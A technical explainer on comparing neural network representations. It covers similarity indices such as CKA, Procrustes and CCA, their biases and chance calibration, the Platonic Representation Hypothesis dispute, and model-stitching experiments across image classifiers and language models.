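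CKA and Procrustes don't have this problem, but their scores also depend on the sample. Williams and colleagues found that the more freedom an index has to align two layers, the more inputs it needs before its score settles. A practical check is to recompute the score on half the inputs. Xiong and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error of a relative of CKA that depends on the numbers of inputs and units but does not worsen as the dimension of the input space grows. They also prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, which the next section discusses.

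The researcher must also decide what counts as a row. A convolutional layer, the standard kind in image networks, applies the same filters at every position, so each image produces one activation per filter at each position. There are three common ways to turn these activations into a matrix.

- Treat every filter at every position as a separate unit. A layer with 128 filters on a 32 × 32 grid then has 131,072 columns, far more than the 10,000 images in a typical test set. Rotations can also mix positions, so a layer whose spatial pattern has been scrambled in the same way for all images counts as identical.
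- Treat every position as its own row, which leaves 128 columns. This preserves the spatial pattern, but both networks need the same grid. Rows from one image also resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate images.
- Average over positions, which gives one row per image but loses the location. A filter that responds with 1 on the left and −1 on the right averages to zero, and so does its mirror image.

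Williams and colleagues recommend the second option for comparisons that should respect spatial structure. The same choice arises with tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. Using one row per token requires both models to split the text in the same places. Averaging over tokens, or using only the last one, avoids that requirement, but the index then measures how similarly the models represent whole passages.

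Layers of different widths are easy to compare with CKA, RSA and mutual nearest neighbours because these methods use tables with one row and column per input. For Procrustes, one can add columns of zeros to the narrower layer or reduce the wider one to its main components. Mean CCA averages over the narrower layer's directions, so its score doesn't reflect anything extra in the wider one. For example, it gives A and the one-unit network C a score of 1, while CKA and Procrustes both give 0.71.

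Rescaling every unit to the same variance also changes what the index tests. In the example, it turns B into A and raises every score to 1. Klabunde and colleagues suggest rescaling for language models such as BERT when the index relies on angles, because a few units with very large means and variances can otherwise dominate the index. They warn that normalization can do harm without a reason of that kind.

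### Reading a layer-by-layer heat map

To compare whole networks, researchers compute the index for every pair of layers and plot the scores as a coloured grid, with one network's layers along each axis. If two networks of the same depth form similar representations in the same order, the brightest cells lie on the diagonal. A bright square spanning several layers means that those layers change the representation very little. It also helps to plot each network against itself, because some patterns come from the architecture. In residual networks, where each block adds its result to a running total, Kornblith and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern, in which layers just after an addition resembled one another but not the layers inside the blocks.

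Kornblith and colleagues made these maps popular in a 2019 study. Earlier work had reported little similarity between the middle layers of networks trained from different seeds. Kornblith's team trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different initial weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. CKA showed a clear correspondence between matching layers, whereas CCA, SVCCA and regression did not. (A later section examines how much this kind of layer-matching test can establish.) When they compared networks of different depths, the deeper network's extra layers appeared to fit between those of the shallower one.

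Wider networks were consistently more similar to one another, as Morcos and colleagues had already found with CCA, and the early layers approached a CKA of 1 at smaller widths than the later layers did. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but different later ones. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the architecture alone did not explain the similarity between trained networks.

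The maps could also reveal unnecessary layers. In a network eight times deeper than the original, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations confirmed this, as their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

These networks were small image classifiers, and they agreed mainly along the directions with the most variance in each layer. The layer just before the classifier had about ten such directions, the same as the number of classes. CKA gives most of its weight to these high-variance directions. Suppose two layers share one direction, and each has twenty others unrelated to anything in the other layer. If the shared direction has ten times the standard deviation of each of the others, CKA is 0.998 and mean CCA is 0.05. A bright cell in a CKA map may therefore reflect very few shared directions.

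### Which index suits which claim

CCA or regression is the natural choice for testing the claim that a linear readout could get the same information from either layer, provided that there are far more inputs than units. Regression is better if the claim is one-directional, for example that a small network's layer contains no information that a large network's layer lacks.

CKA suits the claim that two layers arrange the inputs alike, and it gives the most weight to the prominent differences between inputs. Rank-based RSA suits the weaker claim that the layers order the dissimilarities between inputs alike. Normalized Procrustes depends less on the highest-variance directions than CKA does and, when converted to an angle, allows consistent comparisons among many networks. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance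 limits the average difference between the signals that linear readouts extract from the two layers. If the claim is only that both networks group the same inputs together, mutual nearest neighbours tests it most directly.

None of these indices tests whether individual units match, because a rotation can spread one unit's signal over many others without changing most of the scores. But a linear match in two successive layers is stronger evidence than a match in one. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) considers two ReLU networks whose layers match exactly, up to an invertible linear map and a shift, both before and after a nonlinear step. If the task makes real use of every unit's nonlinearity, the individual units must also match, apart from order and scale. This is because each ReLU unit bends the next layer's response at the inputs where the unit switches on, and a linear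 map cannot move or remove that bend. Exact matches almost never occur in practice, so the paper also proves approximate versions, in which smaller mismatches between layers guarantee that more of the units nearly align.

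## When similarity indices mislead and how to correct them

A similarity index can be close to its maximum for two networks that behave very differently. The four inputs from the previous section have properties x1 = (1, 1, −1, −1) and x2 = (1, −1, 1, −1), to which we add a third, x3 = (1, −1, −1, 1). Network E's layer has two units, with activations x1 and 10·x2. Network F's layer has x3 and 10·x2. The linear CKA between these layers is 0.9999. But each network outputs the sign of its first unit, so the two agree on only two of the four inputs, which is chance level.

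CKA is 0.9999 here because the unit with 10·x2 has 100 times the variance of the other unit. CKA weights directions by the square of their variance, so the unit that determines the output contributes about one part in 10,000 to the score. Normalized Procrustes is also high, at 0.99, but mean CCA and rank-based RSA are both 0.5. A simple check is to remove the largest principal component from each layer and recompute the index. In this example, CKA drops to 0.

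### High-variance directions in a trained network

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt looked for the same problem in BERT. They deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest, and compared the truncated layer with the original. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERTs trained from different seeds. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses only the layer's activations, to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The probe was 80% accurate on the full layer, where guessing would give 50%.

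| Index | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |

CKA changed only after the probe had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance. PWCCA has the opposite weakness of being too sensitive. It measured a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs trained from different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

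### Too few inputs for the width

CKA can also be high when two layers have nothing in common, if the layers are wide and the inputs are few. CKA compares tables of dot products between inputs. The diagonal of each table holds every input's dot product with itself, which is never negative, so the diagonals of any two tables resemble each other. In wide layers with few inputs, the diagonals make up much of the total.

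Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random matrices. For n inputs and layers of p and q units, it simplifies to

CKA between unrelated layers ≈ √[ p/(p + n + 1) × q/(q + n + 1) ]

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers score about 0.09 if each has 100 units, 0.50 if each has 1,000, and 0.91 if each has 10,000.

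Debiased CKA corrects most of this bias. It replaces each of the three terms in CKA's formula with an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. The ratio of these estimates is still biased, and Xiong and colleagues proved that no estimator of CKA is unbiased. But the correction works well in practice. Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near 0. Debiased CKA can be slightly negative.

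Murphy and colleagues also compared two image networks with magnetoencephalography and functional MRI brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA between the networks and the magnetoencephalography recordings stayed the same after the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings and showed no similarity for the correctly matched ones either. Only the functional MRI recordings had a positive debiased CKA with the networks, and it was small.

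The bias may also partly explain why Kornblith and colleagues found wider networks more similar, since it raises such networks' scores when the number of inputs is fixed.

### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

Anyone who can edit a network can change its CKA score on purpose. For example, we can copy network A from the previous section, whose units hold x1 and x2, and add a third unit to the copy that is 10 on the first input and 0 on the others. If we set that unit's outgoing weights to zero, the copy gives exactly the same outputs as the original, but the CKA between their layers is 0.53 instead of 1.

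Davari and colleagues similarly edited trained networks to set the CKA between several layers to values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the networks' behavior, according to a survey of similarity measures by Klabunde and colleagues. CKA is therefore poor evidence if someone has a reason to disguise a network. Because the edits were deliberate, they do not show how often ordinary training produces misleading scores.

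In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out how much the hidden activations of a two-layer linear network can vary without changing its output. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where the matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations and W₂ turns those into outputs. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ cancels them.

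Braun and colleagues derive all the optimal solutions and prove that these solutions can have almost any pattern of hidden activations. For one task, they chose a solution whose activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. Two networks can also have identical hidden layers but different outputs if their W₂ matrices differ, so function and representation can vary independently.

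The hidden activations of a network with nonlinear units can also change while its predictions stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while every predicted label in the training set stayed the same.

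### When representation does follow function

Robustness to noise in the weights removes this freedom, at least in linear networks. Good performance on new data does not, according to Braun and colleagues. Neither does robustness to noise in the inputs, because the error this noise is expected to add depends only on the product W₂W₁.

Suppose a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output has to return its input unchanged. Weights of 1 and 1 do this, as do weights of 10 and 0.1. But the network multiplies a small error in either weight by the other weight. If both weights are equally noisy, the output's average squared error is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second.

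In larger linear networks, the solutions most robust to weight noise are those that keep the hidden activations and output weights as small as possible overall. Braun and colleagues prove that all these solutions have the same table of similarities between the training inputs. If two networks have learned the same task and both are as robust as possible, CKA between them will be 1 on those inputs.

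It is less clear how close ordinary networks come to this. Training often favours small weights, but the proof doesn't cover any particular training method. Experiments with ReLU networks are consistent with the theory. Rescaling units, duplicating them or adding idle ones left the outputs unchanged but made test error rise faster under weight noise.

Yamins and Nayebi's contravariance theory gives another reason to expect agreement. It formalises the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks without redundant units match linearly at a late layer, they also match at the layers before it. Exceptions exist, but randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of producing one. They acknowledge that training could still favour the exceptions and that real networks may have redundant units.

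CKA and RSA can be low even when the theory applies, because two layers with the same features can hold different numbers of copies of each feature. For example, a layer with one unit for x1 and nine identical units for x2 has the same dot products as network B from the previous section. Its CKA with network A is therefore also 0.78, although it has the same two features as A. Yamins and Nayebi describe ways to remove such redundancy before computing the index.

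The two theories are compatible. Contravariance relies on nonlinear steps to determine the individual units, and Braun and colleagues' linear networks have no such steps. When they edited ReLU networks, they added redundancy or rescaled units.

Whether two layers count as similar also depends on the kind of predictor that takes them as input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines usable information as how much a layer lowers the prediction loss of a particular kind of predictor, such as a linear classifier. Networks E and F hold the same information for a predictor of unlimited capacity but not for a linear one, as with A and D in the previous section.

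Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two layers hold the same information about the input, they are functionally similar for every task that the input determines. By functional similarity, they mean similarity in what an ideal reader could extract from the layers. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that networks can have the same representation and different functions, because Braun and colleagues compare the networks' outputs. With unlimited readers, E and F are functionally similar in Almudévar and Ortega's sense, even though their outputs agree only half the time.

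### Testing the indices on known differences

Researchers can't tell from theory which index to trust, so they have tested indices on networks whose differences they could measure. Ding and colleagues took a set of representations, chose the most accurate one as a reference, and used each index to measure its distance from each of the others. They then computed the rank correlation between these distances and the differences in accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that the index ranked the representations in the same order as the differences in accuracy did.

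| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's seed and layer | Sentiment, with a probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT's seed and the components deleted | Sentiment, with a probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed (McCoy and colleagues' BERTs) | HANS pairs where word overlap misleads | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of a smaller BERT | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
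| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of a smaller BERT | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Seed of an image classifier | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | Not computed |

The HANS result is encouraging because indices computed only on ordinary MNLI sentences partly predicted how networks would behave on inputs where the cues conflict. The last three rows show that such predictions often fail.

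The HANS result also weakens the layer-matching test that made CKA popular. In that test, an index succeeds if it pairs each layer with the corresponding layer of a network trained from another seed. This treats differences between seeds as noise, but the seed changed how McCoy and colleagues' BERTs generalised. So an index can do well on the test because it is insensitive to real differences.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark that applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, across 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs.

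- Accuracy: among ten networks that differ only in their seed, do less similar representations go with larger gaps in accuracy?
- Predictions: among the same networks, do less similar representations go with more differences in individual predictions?
- Random labels: can the measure separate groups of networks that learned from different proportions of random labels?
- Shortcuts: can it separate groups whose training data contained an inserted cue that was reliable to different degrees?
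- Augmentation: can it separate groups that trained on data altered to different degrees?
- Layer order: does it rate nearby layers of one network as more alike than distant ones?

No measure did well on everything. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was in the top half in all three. Jaccard similarity, which is little used, ranked first for vision. It divides the number of an input's nearest neighbours that appear in both networks by the number that appear in at least one.

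The shortcut test comes closest to testing mechanism, since the groups of networks learned to rely on different cues. Klabunde and colleagues ran it on inputs with randomly assigned shortcuts, so the cues often conflicted. A score of 1 means a measure separated the groups perfectly. For one image network, CKA, RSA, Procrustes and Jaccard similarity all scored 1.00, while SVCCA scored 0.55. For BERT on film reviews, no measure scored above 0.64, and CKA scored 0.38. CKA's first place for language therefore doesn't mean it can detect a language model's shortcuts.

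Small preprocessing choices also mattered. On the random-label test with the same BERT models, Procrustes scored 0.86 without normalization and 0.49 when both representations were normalized to the same overall size.

The benchmark uses only the last hidden layer, except in the layer-order test. Its designers acknowledge that networks in the same group may still work differently inside. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, have since achieved the best results on the accuracy and prediction tests for language and vision. They turn each table of similarities between inputs into probabilities for a random walk from one input to another. Taking several steps brings out coarser structure, and combining the tables from several layers lets them compare whole networks in a single comparison.

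### Calibrating with shuffled inputs

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić propose a correction for chance that works with any similarity index. They estimate the chance score by comparing the two networks' representations of mismatched inputs.

1. Compute the index with the rows correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that each input in one network is paired with a random input in the other, and recompute the index. Repeat this K times. Gröger and colleagues used 200 shuffles in their tests on random data.
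3. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones and find the threshold τ, the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, this is the 191st lowest of 201.
4. Compute the calibrated score, (real score − τ) / (maximum possible score − τ), and set it to zero if it is negative.
5. Compute the p-value, (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

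For an index with a maximum of 1, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if τ is 0.50, but 0.56 if τ is 0.10.

Researchers often report only the best score among all pairs of layers. This needs a further correction, because the highest of many chance scores is usually well above the average, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Each repetition applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second network, recomputes the whole grid of scores and keeps the highest. The threshold comes from these maxima. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best still inflated the result.

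The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several tokens from one passage, the shuffles have to preserve that grouping. Calibration also doesn't correct for high-variance directions. If networks E and F had hundreds of inputs of each of the four kinds, shuffling would destroy the match in x2, so the real CKA would be far above the threshold and the calibrated score would stay close to 1.

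### The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. To test it, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. More capable language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

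Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs of models, in which a layer had up to eight times as many units as there were inputs. Before calibration, the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability was 0.86 for linear CKA and 0.89 for Procrustes. Calibration reduced these to 0.45 and 0.39, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

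Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the surviving agreement is local. With only 1,024 inputs, two models may share neighbours because the set contains no closer matches. With millions, a vision model may match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same model of car. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the share of common neighbours among the nearest ten fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The share stayed stable when they instead compared the nearest 1% of the set. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data didn't show this drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

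*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues) objects to comparing CKA with mutual nearest neighbours. Unlike mutual nearest neighbours, CKA covers the whole layout and depends on distances, so either property could explain why its trend weakened. To separate the two, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Counting the links that two models' trees share tests the overall layout without requiring equal distances.

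After calibration, this overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. When You and colleagues also required the distances to agree, using a moderately strict setting, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. They therefore think relations between inputs converge both locally and globally, but distances converge much less.

Shi, Han and colleagues respond to all three groups in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those the models shared, so the tree result mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour result. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of Koepke and colleagues' drop to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours are closer together in a larger set, which makes agreement on them a stricter requirement.

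They also argue that calibration itself may have removed CKA's trend. The threshold for a best-layer score depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair that matches best. Suppose one pair scores 0.4 with a chance score of 0.1, and another scores 0.3 with a chance score of 0.3. Calibrated alone, the first pair would score 0.33, but with the shared threshold of 0.3 it scores 0.14. Chance CKA grows with the number of directions a layer effectively uses, so calibration can lower the scores of larger models more.

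For LLaMA-1, a family of language models from Meta, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of single models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend kept its direction after calibration.

The evidence for agreement on neighbours and broad categories is therefore good, but it is still open whether the overall geometry also converges. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that even real convergence would not establish that the models represent a single underlying reality. Convergence would not establish a shared mechanism either, because an image model and a language model may both place two breeds of dog close together even though one works from pixels and the other from words.

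### A correction checklist

| Possible error | What to do |
|---|---|
| A few high-variance directions determine the score | Remove the largest components and recompute; report CCA or regression as well, if there are enough inputs |
| The layers are wide and the inputs few | Use debiased CKA, and check whether the score changes with more inputs |
| The score is no higher than chance | Calibrate it with shuffled inputs, keeping dependent inputs grouped |
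| The score is the best of many pairs of layers | Calibrate the maximum, and also report a pair of layers chosen in advance |
| Agreement on neighbours depends on the size of the set | Vary the number of inputs, with the neighbour count fixed and then with it as a fixed share of the set |
| Duplicated or idle units change the score | Merge duplicates and remove units that have no effect on later layers |
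| The index cannot detect the difference in question | Try it first on networks of the same type that are known to rely on different cues |
| The representations match but the networks use them differently | Follow up with stitching or interventions |

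## How to stitch two networks together

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. A similarity index compares two layers but doesn't test this. Stitching joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of the other, the receiver, and runs the combined network.

1. Freeze the weights of both networks.
2. Choose a layer at which to cut each network, often at the same depth.
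3. Insert an affine map T, which multiplies the sender's activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector.
4. Fit T on training data.
5. Run the combined network on test data and compare it with the receiver on its own.

In symbols, with activations written as rows,

stitched(x) = late_R(T(early_S(x))), where T(h) = hW + c

Here early_S is the sender up to its cut and late_R is the receiver after its cut. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty as the stitched network's error minus the receiver's. A penalty near zero means that the receiver's late layers work about as well with the sender's activations as with the receiver's own. The penalty doesn't measure how often the stitched network and the receiver predict the same label, so *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*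 (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) measures that instead.

### Why the map has to be weak

Networks trained separately need a map between them, if only because their units come in different orders. But a flexible enough map could learn the task itself, and the score would then reveal little about the sender. When Bansal and colleagues retrained all of the receiver's late layers along with the map, the score could fail to distinguish a trained sender from one with random weights.

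They therefore chose maps simple enough to merge into a neighbouring layer, so that the stitched network had the same architecture as the originals. As a control, they used an untrained network as the sender, and the penalty was high, especially at late cuts. A low penalty at a very early cut is weaker evidence, because random early layers lose less of the information the receiver uses.

The choice of map also determines which differences the test ignores. If T may only reorder units, a rotated copy of a layer fails the test, whereas an unrestricted affine map can undo the rotation or any other invertible linear change.

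In convolutional networks, T is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same small matrix at every position in the image. It can mix filters but cannot move information between positions, so a layer with scrambled positions doesn't count as equivalent. Between two layers that each have 128 filters on a 32 × 32 grid, a 1×1 convolution needs 16,512 weights, including constants, while a full affine map would need about 17 billion. In transformers, T is one affine map applied to every token's vector, so it cannot move information between tokens.

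### Four ways to fit the map

Athanasiadis and colleagues compare four losses, the last of which they introduced.

| What T has to match | Loss, averaged over inputs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Cross-entropy between stitched(x) and the correct label | Too lenient: any route to the right answer counts |
| Receiver's outputs | Cross-entropy between stitched(x) and the receiver's probabilities | Too lenient about the route, though T must also reproduce the receiver's mistakes |
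| Receiver's activations at the cut (direct matching) | ‖T(early_S(x)) − early_R(x)‖ | Too strict about differences that later layers ignore |
| Receiver's activations from the cut to the last hidden layer (functional latent alignment) | Weighted average over these layers of ‖stitched activations − receiver's activations‖ / ‖receiver's activations‖ | A compromise: differences at the cut still count, but so does their effect on later layers |

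Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, and it is low when the network gives high probability to the target label. Training with either of the first two losses requires passing gradients through the receiver's late layers. Direct matching with squared errors has an exact solution, the matrix W = X⁺Y, where X and Y are the centred activations of the sender and receiver and X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X.

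The previous section's copy of network A, which has an extra idle unit, shows how direct matching can be too strict. With A as the sender and the copy as the receiver, the least-squares map reproduces the first two units exactly but misses the extra one by 2.5 on every input. The outputs are still identical because no later layer uses that unit. Functional latent alignment also counts the error at the cut, but there is none in any later hidden layer.

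A stitched network can fail even when the direct-matching error is small. When network E sends to network F, the least-squares map explains 99% of the variance in F's layer but sets F's first unit to 0 on every input. F's answer is the sign of that unit, so the stitched network gives the same answer on every input. The score should therefore come from the stitched network's outputs, even when T is fitted to match activations.

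Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched image classifiers, including some trained to resist adversarial images. Direct matching usually gave the lowest agreement with the receiver. Functional latent alignment and matching the receiver's outputs usually gave similar results.

### The first stitching experiments

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers and called the stitched networks "Franken-CNNs". The receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained on ImageNet photographs. Lenc and Vedaldi stitched three similar networks into it, using ImageNet labels to fit the stitching layers. One sender was also trained on ImageNet, another on photographs of places, and the third on both. AlexNet alone had an error rate of 43%.

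| Cut after | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Mixed sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a map between the networks, the error was above 99%. Early layers were therefore nearly interchangeable after a linear map, even between networks trained on different tasks, while later layers were more specific to the task.

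Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared ways to fit the map T. They stitched pairs of networks that had the same architecture but different initial weights, and repeated each experiment ten times. When they fitted T to match the receiver's outputs, stitched ResNet-20 networks came close to the receiver's accuracy at almost every cut. The worst cut, after the first layer, gave 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching worked at many cuts but failed badly at others.

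Gradient training sometimes got stuck when T started from random values, but starting from the least-squares solution worked consistently. A high penalty may therefore reflect a poorly fitted map. Csiszárik and colleagues also forced 80–90% of T's entries to zero. Direct matching then lost much of its accuracy, while a map fitted to the outputs still worked. They concluded that the two layers were not simply reordered copies of each other, since matching them well usually required mixing units.

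Bansal and colleagues tested several architectures, including a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10. They could stitch pairs of networks trained from different seeds at every layer, and error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. They called this stitching connectivity and conjectured that it holds for almost all networks that ordinary training produces. On ImageNet, they stitched senders that had learned their features without labels to a receiver trained with labels. This also worked at every layer, and error rose by up to about 5 percentage points.

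### Low CKA, and representations that are better

Some of these successful stitches joined layers with low CKA. For one pair of CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with labels and the other without, CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Between networks trained from different seeds, CKA was sometimes as low as 0.

Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately produced a similar case. They stitched a network to itself with a map that initially changed nothing, then trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA between the mapped and original activations fell below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy. Their ordinary ResNet stitches had an average CKA of 0.92.

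Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching is the better guide in such cases because it ignores activations that are irrelevant to the task. Idle units lower CKA, as in the copy of network A, but T can give them zero weight. Low CKA therefore shouldn't be treated as proof that two layers are incompatible. The argument gives less support for calling layers equivalent when they stitch well, since the receiver may need only part of what its own layer contains. Networks that rely on different cues can also stitch well, as the next section explains.

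Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which CKA can't do because it gives the same score in both directions. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images, then used each as a sender for a receiver trained on 10,000. With the 25,000-image sender, the stitched network had a lower error than the original receiver, so the penalty was negative. The 10,000-image sender is a control, since any benefit from fitting an extra map should appear there too.

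The amount of data made little difference at the first few layers and the most difference in the middle ones. Bansal and colleagues used this to train a network with fewer resources. They trained its first three and last three layers on only 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full dataset. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original's.

Senders that were wider or had trained for longer also improved their receivers. In the width experiment, stitching a narrow sender to a wide receiver did not help. These results show that weaker networks could still use the features of better ones, where "better" means better for a given task and receiver.

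### A bound on the stitching error

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove that if a linear map predicts the receiver's activations well from the sender's, stitching can't do much harm. Let R be the receiver's mean squared error on the task, and m the mean squared error of the best linear prediction of its activations. Suppose also that the late layers magnify any change in their input by at most a factor κ. Then the best linear stitch satisfies

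stitched error ≤ R + κ²m + 2κ√(mR) = (√R + κ√m)²

The bound holds because fitting T by least squares leaves a root-mean-square error of √m in the activations, which the late layers turn into an output error of at most κ√m. Adding the receiver's own root-mean-square error, √R, and squaring the sum gives the bound. With R = 0.04, m = 0.01 and κ = 2, the stitched error is at most 0.16. With κ = 10 the limit rises to 1.44, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for networks whose late layers are very sensitive.

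The bound is related to kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, through m, which equals the total variance of the receiver's activations minus the part that the sender's activations predict. That predicted part and CKA are both weighted sums of squared correlations between the two layers' components, but CKA weights each correlation by the variances of both components, while the predicted part uses only the receiver's. High CKA therefore doesn't guarantee that m is small relative to what the late layers need. Networks E and F are an extreme case. F's sign function jumps at zero, so no finite κ exists and the bound doesn't apply.

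The theorem shows that good alignment implies a good stitch. The converse does not hold, because the late layers may be insensitive to the mismatch. This is consistent with the low-CKA cases above.

Insulla and colleagues also prove that if the rest of the receiver is linear, the lowest stitched error equals the lowest error of a linear readout from the sender, so stitching just before a linear output layer tests only the sender. For example, take the XOR networks from the first section, with the sum network as the sender and the difference network as the receiver, and let T(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ − 2h₂, 0). The receiver adds the two numbers and returns the right answer on all four inputs, but only because T has already done the sum network's last step.

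### Stitching language models

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) stitched pairs of language models from the same family, with the same tokenizer. It fitted one affine map in each direction by matching activations, because training on next-token prediction would have taken more compute. An extra loss term pushed the two maps towards undoing each other. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

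| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller sender, larger receiver | Larger sender, smaller receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues regard these results as close to the original models' performance. That is reasonable for GPT-2, but the increase from 2.36 to 3.28 for Gemma means the typical probability given to the correct next token fell by about 60%. Larger senders also didn't improve smaller receivers, whereas better senders did in Bansal and colleagues' image experiments. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues' maps matched activations instead of predictions.

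The same maps can transfer individual features. A direction v in one model becomes vW in the other, without the constant c. Chen and colleagues tested this with steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when someone adjusts its activations along them. They took vectors that make Gemma 2B reply in a given language and transferred them to Gemma 9B. With the transferred German vector, 83% of replies were in German, compared with 85% for a vector computed in Gemma 9B. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Transfer generally worked better for languages that were common in web text.

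They also transferred sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. A transferred autoencoder left 42% of the variance in Gemma 9B unexplained, compared with 21% in the 2B model it came from. Transferred autoencoders were more useful as a starting point for further training, which in the Pythia pair reached high accuracy with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch.

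Stitching models from different families is harder. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used affine maps to connect one model's final hidden states to another's output layer, which turns a hidden state into next-token scores. On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% and Llama3-8B 58% on their own. Qwen's states scored 68% with Llama's output layer, while Llama's states scored 48% with Qwen's. Qwen's states also scored 68% with the output layer of Gemma3-270M, a model that scored only 22% on its own.

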